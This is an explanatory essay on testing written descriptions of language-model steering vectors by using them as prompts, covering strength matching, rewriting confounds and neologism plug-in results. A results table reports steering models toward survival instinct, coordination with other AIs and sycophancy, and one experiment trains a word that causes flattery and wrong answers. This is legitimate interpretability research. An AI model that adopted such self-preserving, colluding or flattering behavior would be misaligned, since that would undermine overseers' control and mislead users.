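# Testing descriptions of steering vectors by using them as prompts

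## What a round-trip test compares

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it writes, to change how it behaves. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same, but the answers become, for example, more cheerful or shorter. A round-trip test checks a written description of what the vector does. The tester switches the vector off, gives the model the description as an ordinary instruction, and compares the resulting text with the text produced using the vector. A close match means that the description captured most of the vector's effect on the model's behavior. A poor match means that some of the effect was lost, and it takes further work to find out whether the description caused the mismatch.

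### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities together are the next-token distribution. To produce an answer, software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. In the notation that Im and Li (2025) use in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, with $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for an answer of $L$ tokens,

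$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=0}^{L-1}\pi(y_{t+1}\mid x,\,y_{\le t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the next-token distribution and $y_{\le t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the answer. Anything that changes $\pi$ changes the model's behavior. A model with a habit of short answers, for instance, is one that puts a high probability on the ending token early.

To predict the next token, a model passes each token of the text through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer for one token. In GPT-2-XL, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the list has 1,600 entries. Each layer adds its output to the list it receives, so the list is a running total, and the final total determines the next-token distribution. Layers also carry information forward from earlier tokens to later ones, so an instruction at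 the top of a prompt has its effect by changing the activations of the tokens that follow.

### Adding a vector

Steering skips the instruction and alters the activations directly. At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h+\alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, a fixed direction with as many entries as $h$, and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient, the single number that sets how strong the intervention is. (The names vary. Turner and colleagues call $\alpha$ the injection coefficient, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls it the steering factor.)

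The common way to obtain $v$ is a difference of means. The experimenter collects two sets of texts, one with the wanted property and one without it, records the activations at the same layer for both, and subtracts the average of the second set from the average of the first. For $N$ matched pairs this comes to

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right).$$

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a vector for brevity by adding a sentence such as "The answer should be brief" to the end of ordinary requests. They compared the last-token activations for each request with and without the added sentence, and averaged the differences. The texts can also be demonstrations of a behavior. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*,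 used pairs of multiple-choice questions that differ only in the answer letter at the end, with one letter standing for the behavior and the other for its opposite.

Taking the mean is justified mathematically because it gives the single vector that brings the "without" activations closest to their "with" partners in average squared distance. Minimizing the expected value of $\lVert h^{+}-h^{-}-v\rVert^{2}$ by setting its derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives the mean difference, $v=\mathbb{E}[h^{+}-h^{-}]$, a result Im and Li state as a theorem. This shift is the best on average but may not be good for a particular prompt. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering effects vary a great deal from one input to the next and often run opposite to the intended direction.

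The coefficient matters as much as the direction. Stolfo and colleagues asked a model for a movie plot involving a dream, fist fighting and a superpower. With the brevity vector at a coefficient of 0, the answer had 324 words. It had 228 words at 5, 203 at 10, 81 at 20, and 23, in a single sentence, at 40. A negative coefficient has the opposite effect. When Panickssery and colleagues added a vector for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model called a diet of nothing but dessert a great idea, but it declined to endorse the diet when they subtracted the vector. Coefficients are hard to compare across papers because Stolfo and colleagues rescale $v$ to length one before multiplying, while *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps whatever length the raw averages produce. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of coefficients because large ones made the text worse, as judged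 by both human readers and GPT-4.

One might think that a vector made this way needs no description, since the experimenter knows what went into it. Stolfo and colleagues ran into a counterexample. They built vectors from instructions to leave a certain word out of the answer, and adding those vectors made the model *more* likely to use the word. "Avoids the word" was an accurate account of the instructions and a wrong account of the vector. (They got the effect they wanted by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it.)

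### From vector to words and back

A person or another language model can describe a steering vector by comparing steered outputs with unsteered ones and writing down what changed. Researchers can also ask the model itself. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a model a new word that caused single-sentence answers, then asked that model for synonyms of the word. A separate model, called an activation verbalizer, can also translate a vector's numbers into text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations and about differences between activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied another kind of verbalizer to such differences. A difference-of-means vector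 is an average of activation differences, so it is a natural input for these tools.

Suppose somebody reads a hundred outputs steered by a vector that makes answers short and blunt, and writes the description "gives short answers". To make the return trip, the tester turns the description into an instruction, "Give short answers", and places this description prompt in the model's context. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, such prompts go in front of the user's request. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reproduces one that asks for references to programming constructs and data structures, followed by the question "How can I make a cake?" Hewitt and colleagues made a similar return trip for their new words and called it plug-in evaluation.

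The test then involves the same model under three conditions, each of which is a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$:

- $p_0(y\mid x)$, unsteered: no vector and no description prompt.
- $p_s(y\mid x)$, steered: the model computes every next-token distribution with $h+\alpha v$ in place of $h$ wherever the experimenter applies the vector, and sees no description prompt.
- $p_d(y\mid x)$, prompted: the model sees the description prompt together with $x$, and nobody touches its activations.

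Texts drawn from $p_s$ are steered outputs and texts drawn from $p_d$ are prompted outputs. For an invented example, let $x$ be "Is my business plan any good?" and let $y$ be the answer "No.", which consists of three tokens, for the word, the full stop and the ending. The unsteered model might give these tokens probabilities of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.10, so $p_0(y\mid x)=0.0002$. With the vector they might be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so $p_s(y\mid x)=0.36$. With the instruction "Give short answers" they might be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, so $p_d(y\mid x)=0.144$. The instruction makes this answer much more likely, but not as likely as the vector does.

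The comparison means little without the unsteered condition. If a vector barely changes the model, then $p_s$ is close to $p_0$, and a description prompt that also changes very little will appear to match. The useful measure is how much of the distance from $p_0$ to $p_s$ the description prompt covers. For the movie plot above, the vector removed 243 words at a coefficient of 20. If a description prompt cut the same answer to 120 words (again an invented number), it would have removed 204 words, or 84% as many.

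That percentage measures only length. A prompted answer can have the right word count but be polite where the steered answer is blunt, and counting words would miss the difference. Comparing entire distributions with a measure such as KL divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are equal, would detect it even if nobody had thought to check for bluntness.

### When the prompted text falls short

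If $p_d$ falls short of $p_s$, the description may be incomplete, as it is here, where it includes "short" but leaves out "blunt". Or the description may be complete but the instruction poorly worded. For example, "Be blunt" could lead the model to be rude, when the steered outputs were only plain.

The strength might also be wrong. Each value of $\alpha$ gives a different $p_s$, yet "gives short answers" describes the brevity vector equally well at $\alpha = 10$, where it left 203 words, and at $\alpha = 40$, where it left 23. A high coefficient may also damage the output in ways that no sensible description would mention. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) notes that steering toward longer reasoning can raise the rate of failed outputs, and that these can be disproportionately long, so it excludes them when measuring length and counts them separately.

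The remaining possible cause of a mismatch is that prompts and vectors act on the model differently. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took responses that a model had written under a steering prompt, ran the model over them with and without the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to measure the prompt's effect at each token. For prompts that ask for sycophancy, on Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others. A vector with a fixed coefficient changes the activations by the same amount at every token where the experimenter applies it. An instruction to be short might mostly affect the few places where an answer could stop, while the vector also affects every word in between. If so, the two would produce somewhat different text even if the description were flawless.

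Mismatches occur even when the wording is hardly in doubt. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to answers showing a behavior, across 50 multiple-choice questions, and reported results for all three conditions. They wrote the prompts themselves to tell the model to exhibit the behavior they had built the vector for.

| Behavior | Unsteered | Steered (multiplier +1) | Prompted |
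|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or change) | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Myopic reward (preferring rewards now) | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

If we treat this table as a round-trip test, "corrigible" passes and "hallucinates" fails, because the hallucination prompt had no visible effect. The hallucination vector may do something that the word "hallucination" doesn't cover, or a chat model may resist an instruction to make things up. The results are consistent with both explanations. For myopic reward and refusal, the prompt had a larger effect than the vector, and a larger multiplier on the vector might close that gap.

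Stolfo and colleagues found a wider gap with instructions about format. Models complied about 30% of the time when steered with vectors built from those instructions, up from roughly 10%, and between 60% and 90% of the time when given the instructions as text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the size of the gap depends on the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting, but only 51.4 for imitating public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Results like these are the reason to run a known-instruction control, a round trip on a vector built from a known instruction, before blaming a description for any remaining gap.

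### Claims that a vector has no description

This bears on whether steering can produce behavior that words can't describe. Turner and colleagues suspect something similar, though they did not test it. They imagine a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Because nothing in its training data is both eloquent and mathematical, there may be no prompt that gets eloquent mathematics out of it, but a vector might do so by activating both abilities at once. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that almost surely no prompt reproduces steered activations exactly, but matching activations exactly is a much stricter requirement than producing similar text.

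A failed round trip is, on its own, weak evidence that no words can reproduce a steering vector's effect. It shows only that one wording, at one strength, did not reproduce one vector's effect. Supporting the broader claim requires trying better descriptions, matching the strength, and finding out how much of the effect even the right words recover. A success is more informative, because a single instruction that reproduces the steered behavior refutes the claim for that behavior, at least on the tested prompts.

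A description that passes the test describes what the vector makes the model do, but it leaves open which concept, if any, the vector represents inside the model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, from experiments on two models and five traits, that many geometrically different vectors produce the same behavior. A description that passes for one of them should pass for the others too.

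## Turning a description into an instruction of matched strength

A description such as "the outputs become evasive" is a statement about texts, so a tester has to turn it into an instruction before giving it to the unsteered model. The instruction's wording, position in the context and strength all affect the prompted outputs. The tester has to settle these before comparing prompted and steered outputs, because otherwise a difference between them may come from the conversion rather than the description.

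### Writing the directive

The first step is to rephrase the description as an instruction. "The outputs become evasive" turns into "Be evasive" or "Avoid giving direct answers". The instruction has to keep any qualification in the description, so "slightly evasive when the question asks for an opinion" turns into "When a question asks for an opinion, be slightly evasive".

The steering prompts in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) are examples of finished directives. A language model wrote each one from the name of a concept. In the earlier example about programming constructs and data structures, which *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reproduces, the prompt tells the model to include such references "even if they don't directly relate to the question". Without that clause, a model asked for a cake recipe might leave the data structures out.

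A directive can also assign the model a role. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), used the template "You are [persona description]", followed by the question. A role may add traits that the description doesn't contain. For example, "You are an evasive person" could make the model sound nervous or guilty when the steered outputs were only vague.

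The experimenter also has to choose where to put the directive. *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt (a message that comes before the conversation and applies to all of it) telling the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. AxBench puts the directive directly before the request. In either place, as Heyman and Vandeputte point out, the directive changes the activations of the request's tokens as well as those of the answer. A directive after the request can affect only what follows it. This matters when comparing the directive with the vector because experimenters also differ in where they apply the vector. Many add it to every token of the prompt and the answer, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* includes vectors that act on as few as two tokens of the prompt. If the experimenter adds the vector only while the model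 writes its answer, a directive at the top of the context acts on more tokens than the vector does. It's worth testing the directive both in the system prompt and directly before the request, and reporting both results.

A description should be tested with several paraphrases of the instruction, because a single prompt may fail on account of its wording. For "evasive", these might be "Be evasive", "Avoid giving direct answers", "Don't commit to a clear position" and "Answer in a roundabout way". If one of them falls short of the steered outputs and the others match, its wording is probably the cause. If all of them miss in the same way, wording is an unlikely explanation and the description itself may be wrong. "Refuse to answer" doesn't belong in the set, because a refusal is a different behavior.

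The sampling settings must also be the same in all three conditions. Temperature controls how often sampling produces a token other than the most probable one. A cap on answer length can hide an effect completely. Wu and colleagues generated at most 128 tokens per answer. In the brevity experiment by Stolfo and colleagues, the unsteered movie plot had 324 words and the mildly steered one had 228. A 128-token cap would have cut both to the same length.

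Finally, the test needs questions that the describer never saw. Somebody who reads a hundred steered answers about cooking may write "recommends butter", which fits only those answers. The tester also needs a separate group of questions for choosing the strength and, if only one paraphrase will be tested, for choosing that too. Picking the best of five wordings on the final test questions would inflate the description's score. In AxBench, for example, Wu and colleagues drew ten requests for each concept, chose the steering coefficient on five and scored it on the other five. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, drew twenty and split them repeatedly, each time choosing the strength on one part and scoring it on the rest.

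### Matching the strength

A tester sets a steering vector's strength with a numerical coefficient, but can adjust a prompt's strength only with words such as "slightly" and "always". Nobody knows in advance which coefficient corresponds to "always", so the tester has to measure it.

The procedure starts with the prompted outputs. A judge, usually another language model, rates how strongly they show the trait. (Bas and Novak used GPT-4.1 with a scale from 0 to 100.) The tester then sweeps the coefficient, generates steered outputs at each value, and has the same judge rate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Be evasive" scores 62, and that the steered outputs score 48 at a coefficient of 2 and 70 at a coefficient of 3. A straight line between those two points reaches 62 at

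$$2+\frac{62-48}{70-48}\approx 2.64.$$

The tester generates fresh steered outputs at 2.64, checks that they do score about 62, and compares those with the prompted ones.

However, the description was based on outputs at a particular coefficient, and changing the coefficient changes the behavior described, as it did with the brevity vector. The alternative is to keep the original coefficient and vary the wording of the instruction, from "Be slightly evasive" to "Always be as evasive as you can". This tests the original behavior, but wording allows only coarse changes in strength. A reasonable compromise is to find the degree word that gives the closest match at the original coefficient, then adjust the coefficient slightly and report the results at both settings.

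Choosing the coefficient that performs best is a different exercise, although it uses the same sweep. Wu and colleagues tried 14 values per concept and kept the one with the highest overall score, which combines three ratings from 0 to 2: how well the answer includes the concept, how well it addresses the request, and how fluent it is. The combination is a harmonic mean,

$$\text{overall}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

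so one bad rating drags the whole score down. This is a sensible way to ask which method works better. It does not make the two methods equally strong, and for a round-trip test equal strength is what counts.

The trait score also may not rise steadily with the coefficient. Bas and Novak swept the coefficient from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the trait score followed an inverted U, peaking at a low or moderate coefficient, while coherence fell throughout. Wu and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they steered at earlier layers, but a roughly steady rise at later ones. With an inverted U, a prompted score of 62 can match two coefficients, one on the way up and one on the way down. The lower one is nearly always the right choice, because the text at the higher one is less coherent and no description of the trait would explain that loss of coherence.

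Sometimes the curves never meet. If the steered outputs peak at 55 and even the mildest instruction scores 62, the tester has to compare the two where they are closest and report the 7-point gap. This could easily happen with imitations of public figures, where Bas and Novak found that steering scored far below prompting.

A prompt and a vector with equal trait scores can still have different side effects. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that Gemma-2-9B correctly answered 93.0% of a short set of arithmetic problems without steering, 88.6% with AxBench-style steering prompts, and 8.6% with one kind of trained vector applied to every token. The paper did not match the prompts and vectors for strength, so the size of the difference is only suggestive, but a tester who reported only the trait score would miss it. Heyman and Vandeputte instead control for coherence when they compare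 how well steering methods produce a trait.

Each of these choices picks out one point on a curve, and a reader needs to see the whole curve to judge the choice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) sweeps the coefficient and plots four measures against it, including the number of tokens and the distance between steered and unsteered activations. On Qwen3.6-27B, answer lengths differed so much between conditions that the paper compares activations using only the first 50 tokens of each answer. A round-trip test on a vector that shortens answers would need a similar precaution.

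Once the tester has set the coefficient so that both sets of outputs score 62 for evasiveness, their agreement on evasiveness is not evidence for the description. Evidence has to come from properties the tester did not match, such as length, tone, word choice, and which questions get an evasive answer.

### Why a small mismatch can look large

How much a small mismatch in strength matters depends on where the test sits on the curve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available account of the curve's shape. It treats a model's behavior as if it reflected a degree of belief in a concept, for instance that the model should answer as a narcissist would. Both a steering vector and examples of the behavior in the context can change this belief.

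Their main experiments cover five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 statements, and the model answers yes or no to whether it would say each one. The researchers put between 0 and 128 examples before the question, each answered as the persona would, varied the steering coefficient, and recorded the probability $p$ of the persona's answer.

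The model they fitted works in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is one half, positive above that and negative below. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of a concept after some evidence equal the log odds before it (the prior) plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that the log odds rise in a straight line as the activation moves along that direction. Adding a vector moves the activation by the same amount whatever the text is, so steering adds a constant, like a change in the prior. Examples add evidence, with diminishing returns. With $\alpha$ for the steering coefficient and $N$ for the number of examples,

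$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a\alpha+b+\gamma N^{1-\delta}.$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set how quickly examples accumulate. (Bigelow and colleagues write $m$ for the coefficient and $\alpha$ for the exponent called $\delta$ here.)

The formula gives an exchange rate between steering and context. Setting the log odds to zero and solving for $N$ gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

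$$N^{*}=\left[-\frac{a\alpha+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\delta)}.$$

With invented values of $a=4$, $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the unsteered model needs 16 examples. A coefficient of 0.5 halves the deficit and reduces the number to 4.

The formula fits well. On Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for coefficients left out of the fitting correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and predictions of $N^{*}$ correlated at 0.97. Results were similar on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The formula breaks down at large coefficients, where the answers drift toward 50/50, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. Calling the two terms in the formula's sum "prior" and "evidence" is an interpretation. The data support only the claims that the two effects are additive and that each has roughly the predicted shape.

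A straight line in log odds is an S-shaped curve in probability. The table below shows the effect of a coefficient that is 0.25 too high, with the same invented values $a=4$ and $b=-4$ and no examples.

| Intended coefficient | Probability of the trait | Probability at 0.25 higher | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.011 |

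The error in strength is the same in every row, but it produces a gap of 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve and only one point near the top. The first gap could be mistaken for a serious failure of the description, and the second for a perfect match. The top of the curve is therefore a bad place to test, since a prompt and a vector of quite different strengths can both score 0.98 or 0.99.

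Converting scores to log odds helps match the strength of a prompt to that of a vector. In the results from Panickssery and colleagues shown earlier, the prompt beat the vector by 15 points for myopic reward (0.81 against 0.66) and by 9 points for refusal (0.95 against 0.86). In log odds, however, the gap is larger for refusal (about 1.1) than for myopic reward (about 0.8). If log odds rose linearly with the multiplier, the vector would need a multiplier of about 2.1 to match the prompt for myopic reward and about 3.1 for refusal. These figures are rough because they come from averages over 50 questions and nobody has checked whether the relationship is linear for those vectors.

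Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to examples in the context, not to instructions. If an instruction also adds a fixed amount, $d$, to the log odds, the matching coefficient would be $d/a$. This is a natural guess, but an instruction may have a large effect on one question and none on another. The main experiments also concern a yes-or-no answer, where there is only one quantity to match, while a page of evasive prose has many. I would use the formula to choose which range of coefficients to test and how finely to space them, but still measure the match directly.

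### Errors that enter with the rewriting

An instruction of matched strength may still differ from the description in ways that spoil the test, most often by naming the trait but dropping its conditions. If the description was "evasive when asked for opinions", the instruction "Be evasive" may also make the model evasive when asked for a recipe, which the vector never did. The tester would then count this mismatch against the description, even though the description correctly limited the evasiveness to opinions.

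Conditions in a description are hard to handle because they can arise even when the vector pushes equally hard on every question. Suppose a vector adds 3 to the log odds of an evasive answer, whatever the question. If a question about politics drew an evasive answer 30% of the time, it now draws one 90% of the time. For a question about recipes, the rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, which is too small a change for a reader of the outputs to notice. "Evasive about politics, not about recipes" is therefore an accurate description, although the vector pushes equally hard on both. Nobody can tell beforehand whether the prompt "Be evasive" would do the same, so it makes sense to test the instruction with and without the condition, on both kinds of question.

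A directive can also give the model examples to copy, because descriptions often include quotations, as in "evasive, with phrases like 'it depends who you ask'". Bigelow and colleagues found that examples alone could make a model adopt a persona, and Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few. If a directive contains pieces of steered text, a match may therefore come mostly from the model imitating those samples rather than following the description. The tester should remove quotations before the test, or run the directive with and without them and report the difference.

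The last error comes from letting a language model do the rewriting. Jørgensen and Hansen, following the AxBench procedure, gave GPT-4o-mini a topic such as "baseball" and asked for a prompt. Under their example prompt, the model "must always incorporate the concept of baseball" into its responses. The topic was a single word, so "must always" came from the rewriting. This is fine in a benchmark, where the aim is a prompt that works, but in a round-trip test it credits the description with the rewriter's improvements. A capable rewriter that has also seen the steered outputs could even repair a poor description without anyone noticing.

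The rewriter should see only the description and change only its grammar. A second reader can then compare the two texts and strike out whatever the description doesn't support. It also helps to test a plain template, "Write so that the following is true of your answer", followed by the description word for word. If the rewritten instruction matches the steered outputs and the template doesn't, the tester should find out what the rewriting added before crediting the description. The template could also fail because it is clumsy or because the model refuses to follow it. A known-instruction control helps show how far an instruction can fall short even when its content is right.

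## Experiments that put the description back into the model

The plug-in evaluation by Hewitt and colleagues is the most complete experiment of this kind. They trained a new word that changes how a model answers, had the model describe the word, and put the description in the prompt in place of the word. They trained an input embedding, not a vector added to later activations, so their results are only indirect evidence about steering vectors.

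A token's embedding is the list of numbers that enters the model's first layer wherever that token appears. Hewitt and colleagues added one token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained its embedding while keeping the rest of the model frozen. The embedding enters only at the new token's position in the prompt, so it influences the answer only through what later tokens take from that position. A steering vector usually acts at a later layer and on many tokens, often including those of the answer. Training also fixes the strength of the new token's embedding, so it has no coefficient to adjust.

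The same procedure can be used for steering vectors, and the measurement can mislead in the same ways. The scores may differ, though. A new word and its description both reach the model through its context, so a description may replace a new word more easily than it could replace a steering vector, which is added halfway through the network.

### From training data to a description

The main experiment covers seven behaviors: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, heavy use of the word "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. The researchers took questions from LIMA, a collection of varied user requests, and had a stronger language model answer them with an added instruction, such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible." They then replaced the instruction with "Give me a ~flattery answer". The word "~flattery" is a label for human readers, and Gemma receives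 only a new embedding in its place. This embedding starts as a copy of the one for a neutral word, either "accurate" or "single", and is trained to make answers like the stronger model's more probable than Gemma's ordinary ones. The researchers trained each new word on 700 questions with three answers each and tested it on 100 other questions.

Gemma's training included no description of the behavior. To get one, the researchers asked for synonyms of the new word. They then put each synonym in the same sentence in place of the new word, as in "Give me an unrivaled answer."

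A single word conveys little, so the researchers also wrote a questionnaire with twelve questions. It has four requests: list five synonyms for the word, describe what such responses are like, describe the sentiment of the coming answer, and write an instruction that would cause the behavior. Each request has three versions, one plain and two with an added remark that the user is trying to understand the model. Every question ends with the phrase used in training, "Give me a ~flattery answer", so that the word works as it did then. The researchers also wrote the opening words of each reply to keep Gemma on the question.

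For comparison, Gemma also answered an almost identical questionnaire without the new word. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, then condensed both sets of answers into one instruction, which is used as both the long description and the description prompt.

### How much of the behavior returned

Hewitt and colleagues report each result as the fraction of a gap that it closes:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{x-\text{base}}{\text{training data}-\text{base}}.$$

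Here $x$ is the average score of the answers under test, "base" is Gemma's average score with no added instruction, and "training data" is the average score of the answers used to train the word. Depending on the behavior, the score is a count of words or sentences, the percentage of words that are "like", or a 1-to-10 rating by Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Heavy use of "like" is one example. The word makes up 0.3% of Gemma's ordinary answers and 9.0% of the training data, a gap of 8.7 percentage points. The long description closed 32% of the gap, so "like" made up about $0.3+0.32\times 8.7\approx 3.1$ percent of the prompted answers. The new word closed 103% of the gap, for a rate of 9.3%.

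The first four columns of numbers below are gap-closed scores from the paper. The last column is the description's effect divided by the new word's effect, calculated from the paper's raw averages.

| Behavior | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym | Description relative to new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% | 105% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% | 104% |
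| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| Use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% | 31% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% | 97% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% | 80% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% | 123% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% | 91% |

For a round-trip test the last column is the more relevant one, because the description should match what the new word does, whether or not the word learned its training data well. For long answers, for example, the description scored only 39%, but the new word itself scored 36%. Answers averaged 1,061 words with the description and 1,046 with the new word, so the description reproduced the word's effect on length almost exactly, though both fell short of the training data's average of 1,512.

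The row for short answers has the opposite problem. The scores of 105% and 110% are close, but the new word produced answers of 54 words on average and the description produced answers of 23. Gemma's ordinary answers run to 787 words, so a difference of 31 words changes the score by less than five points, even though a reader would notice that one set of answers was less than half as long as the other.

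The averages can also be misleading, because a score above 100% is as much a mismatch as one below it. In the average of 83%, the 27 points above 100% for wrong answers offset the 24 points below 100% for refusal. Excluding wrong answers, the description averages 76% and the new word 90%.

Even so, the long descriptions, which are a few sentences of instruction, worked better than examples. For five of the behaviors, Hewitt and colleagues also tried to teach the small Gemma model the new word by putting ten examples in its context, without any training. The examples closed 46% of the gap on average, or 45% if we leave out wrong answers. On the same five behaviors, the long descriptions closed 87%, or 77% without wrong answers.

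### What the summarizer may have added

Each question in the questionnaire contains the phrase that triggers the behavior, so Gemma's replies both describe the behavior and display it. Gemini read these replies before writing its summary, so it could have used the samples of the behavior to fill gaps in the description. The same risk arises with a rewriter that has seen the steered outputs.

Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like". Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone" as synonyms for that word, and described the responses as focusing on individual elements. Neither is about the word "like", but many of the replies use it heavily. In one, Gemma calls itself "like, a big computer brain". Gemini's summary includes an instruction to use fillers such as "like" and "you know?" frequently. If Gemini inferred this from the style of the replies, the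 most useful part of the description came from Gemini and not from what Gemma could report about its new word.

This weakens the claim that the model described the word itself, though it doesn't invalidate the plug-in score, which tests a description regardless of who wrote it. One could check that claim by having Gemini summarize only the statements about the behavior, with the style edited out, or by skipping the summary and testing Gemma's replies one at a time.

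The description also recovered less than a third of the new word's effect, even though it includes the right filler word. The original instruction was to use "like" as much as possible, whereas the instruction in the description is to use it "frequently", along with a solitary tone, short sentences and remarks about being an artificial entity. Either the weaker wording or the extra requests might explain the shortfall. Changing one at a time would show which, but nobody seems to have tried it.

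### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

The idea for plug-in evaluation came from an informal early experiment. Hewitt and colleagues had trained a word to produce single-sentence answers and prompted Gemma for ten synonyms. Its output included "no", "lack", "absence" and "void", along with a claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". The researchers thought "lack" had little to do with brevity, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to the questions cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap by the formula above. Gemini-2.5-Flash had never encountered the trained word, yet its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

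They use "machine-only synonyms" to mean words that look odd or unrelated to people but reliably cause the same behavior in the model as the trained word. Another example is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering and closed 25% of that gap.

Hewitt goes further in his blog post about the project, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, and calls "lack" a better descriptor of the trained word than "single-sentence" because it matches the word's tone more closely. When asked for a tiramisu recipe and a "lack answer", Gemma listed the ingredients in one-word sentences and finished with "Repeat." Hewitt writes that the trained word also produces this curtness, while a plain request for a single sentence doesn't. Counting sentences doesn't measure curtness, and if anything it penalizes "lack", since a list of one-word sentences has a higher count than one long, chatty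 sentence. So "lack" may be closer in style despite scoring lower, although the evidence is Hewitt's impression and a few samples.

It is less clear that "lack" is a synonym only for machines. "A lack answer" is not normal English, but a person guessing at its meaning would probably think the answer leaves something out. The effect on Gemini fits that reading at least as well as it fits a meaning that only machines share. The evidence that these words are unintuitive is currently the researchers' own impression of them. Asking people to write "lack answers" and counting their sentences would be a simple test.

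The other synonyms may reflect where the embedding started as much as what training added to it. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of the one for "accurate", and the synonyms Gemma gave for it, "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", look like synonyms for that starting word. The words for heavy use of "like" resemble its starting word, "single", in the same way. Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so the 36% for "exact" is only nine points better than the neutral starting word. Plug-in scores for single words need a comparison with unrelated adjectives in the same sentence, because "Give me a ___ answer" may shorten the output whatever goes in the blank.

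Machine-only synonyms also show that a description can pass the test without helping a person understand the steering vector. If a vector's description were "lack", the prompted outputs might match the steered ones, but someone who read only the description would still not know what outputs to expect.

### The wrong behavior with a high score

The description for wrong answers scored 127%, the highest of any description. Gemini-2.5-Pro rated the wrongness of answers from 1 to 10. Answers prompted with the description averaged 9.3, compared with 7.8 for the new word, 7.6 for the training data and 1.3 for ordinary Gemma.

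The description suggests a different behavior. The instruction behind the training data was to give an answer that was "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect". Under the description, the answer to any question is a single word picked at random from a small list, or a random string of characters. The description rules out complete sentences and coherent explanations, and allows truncated text and misspellings.

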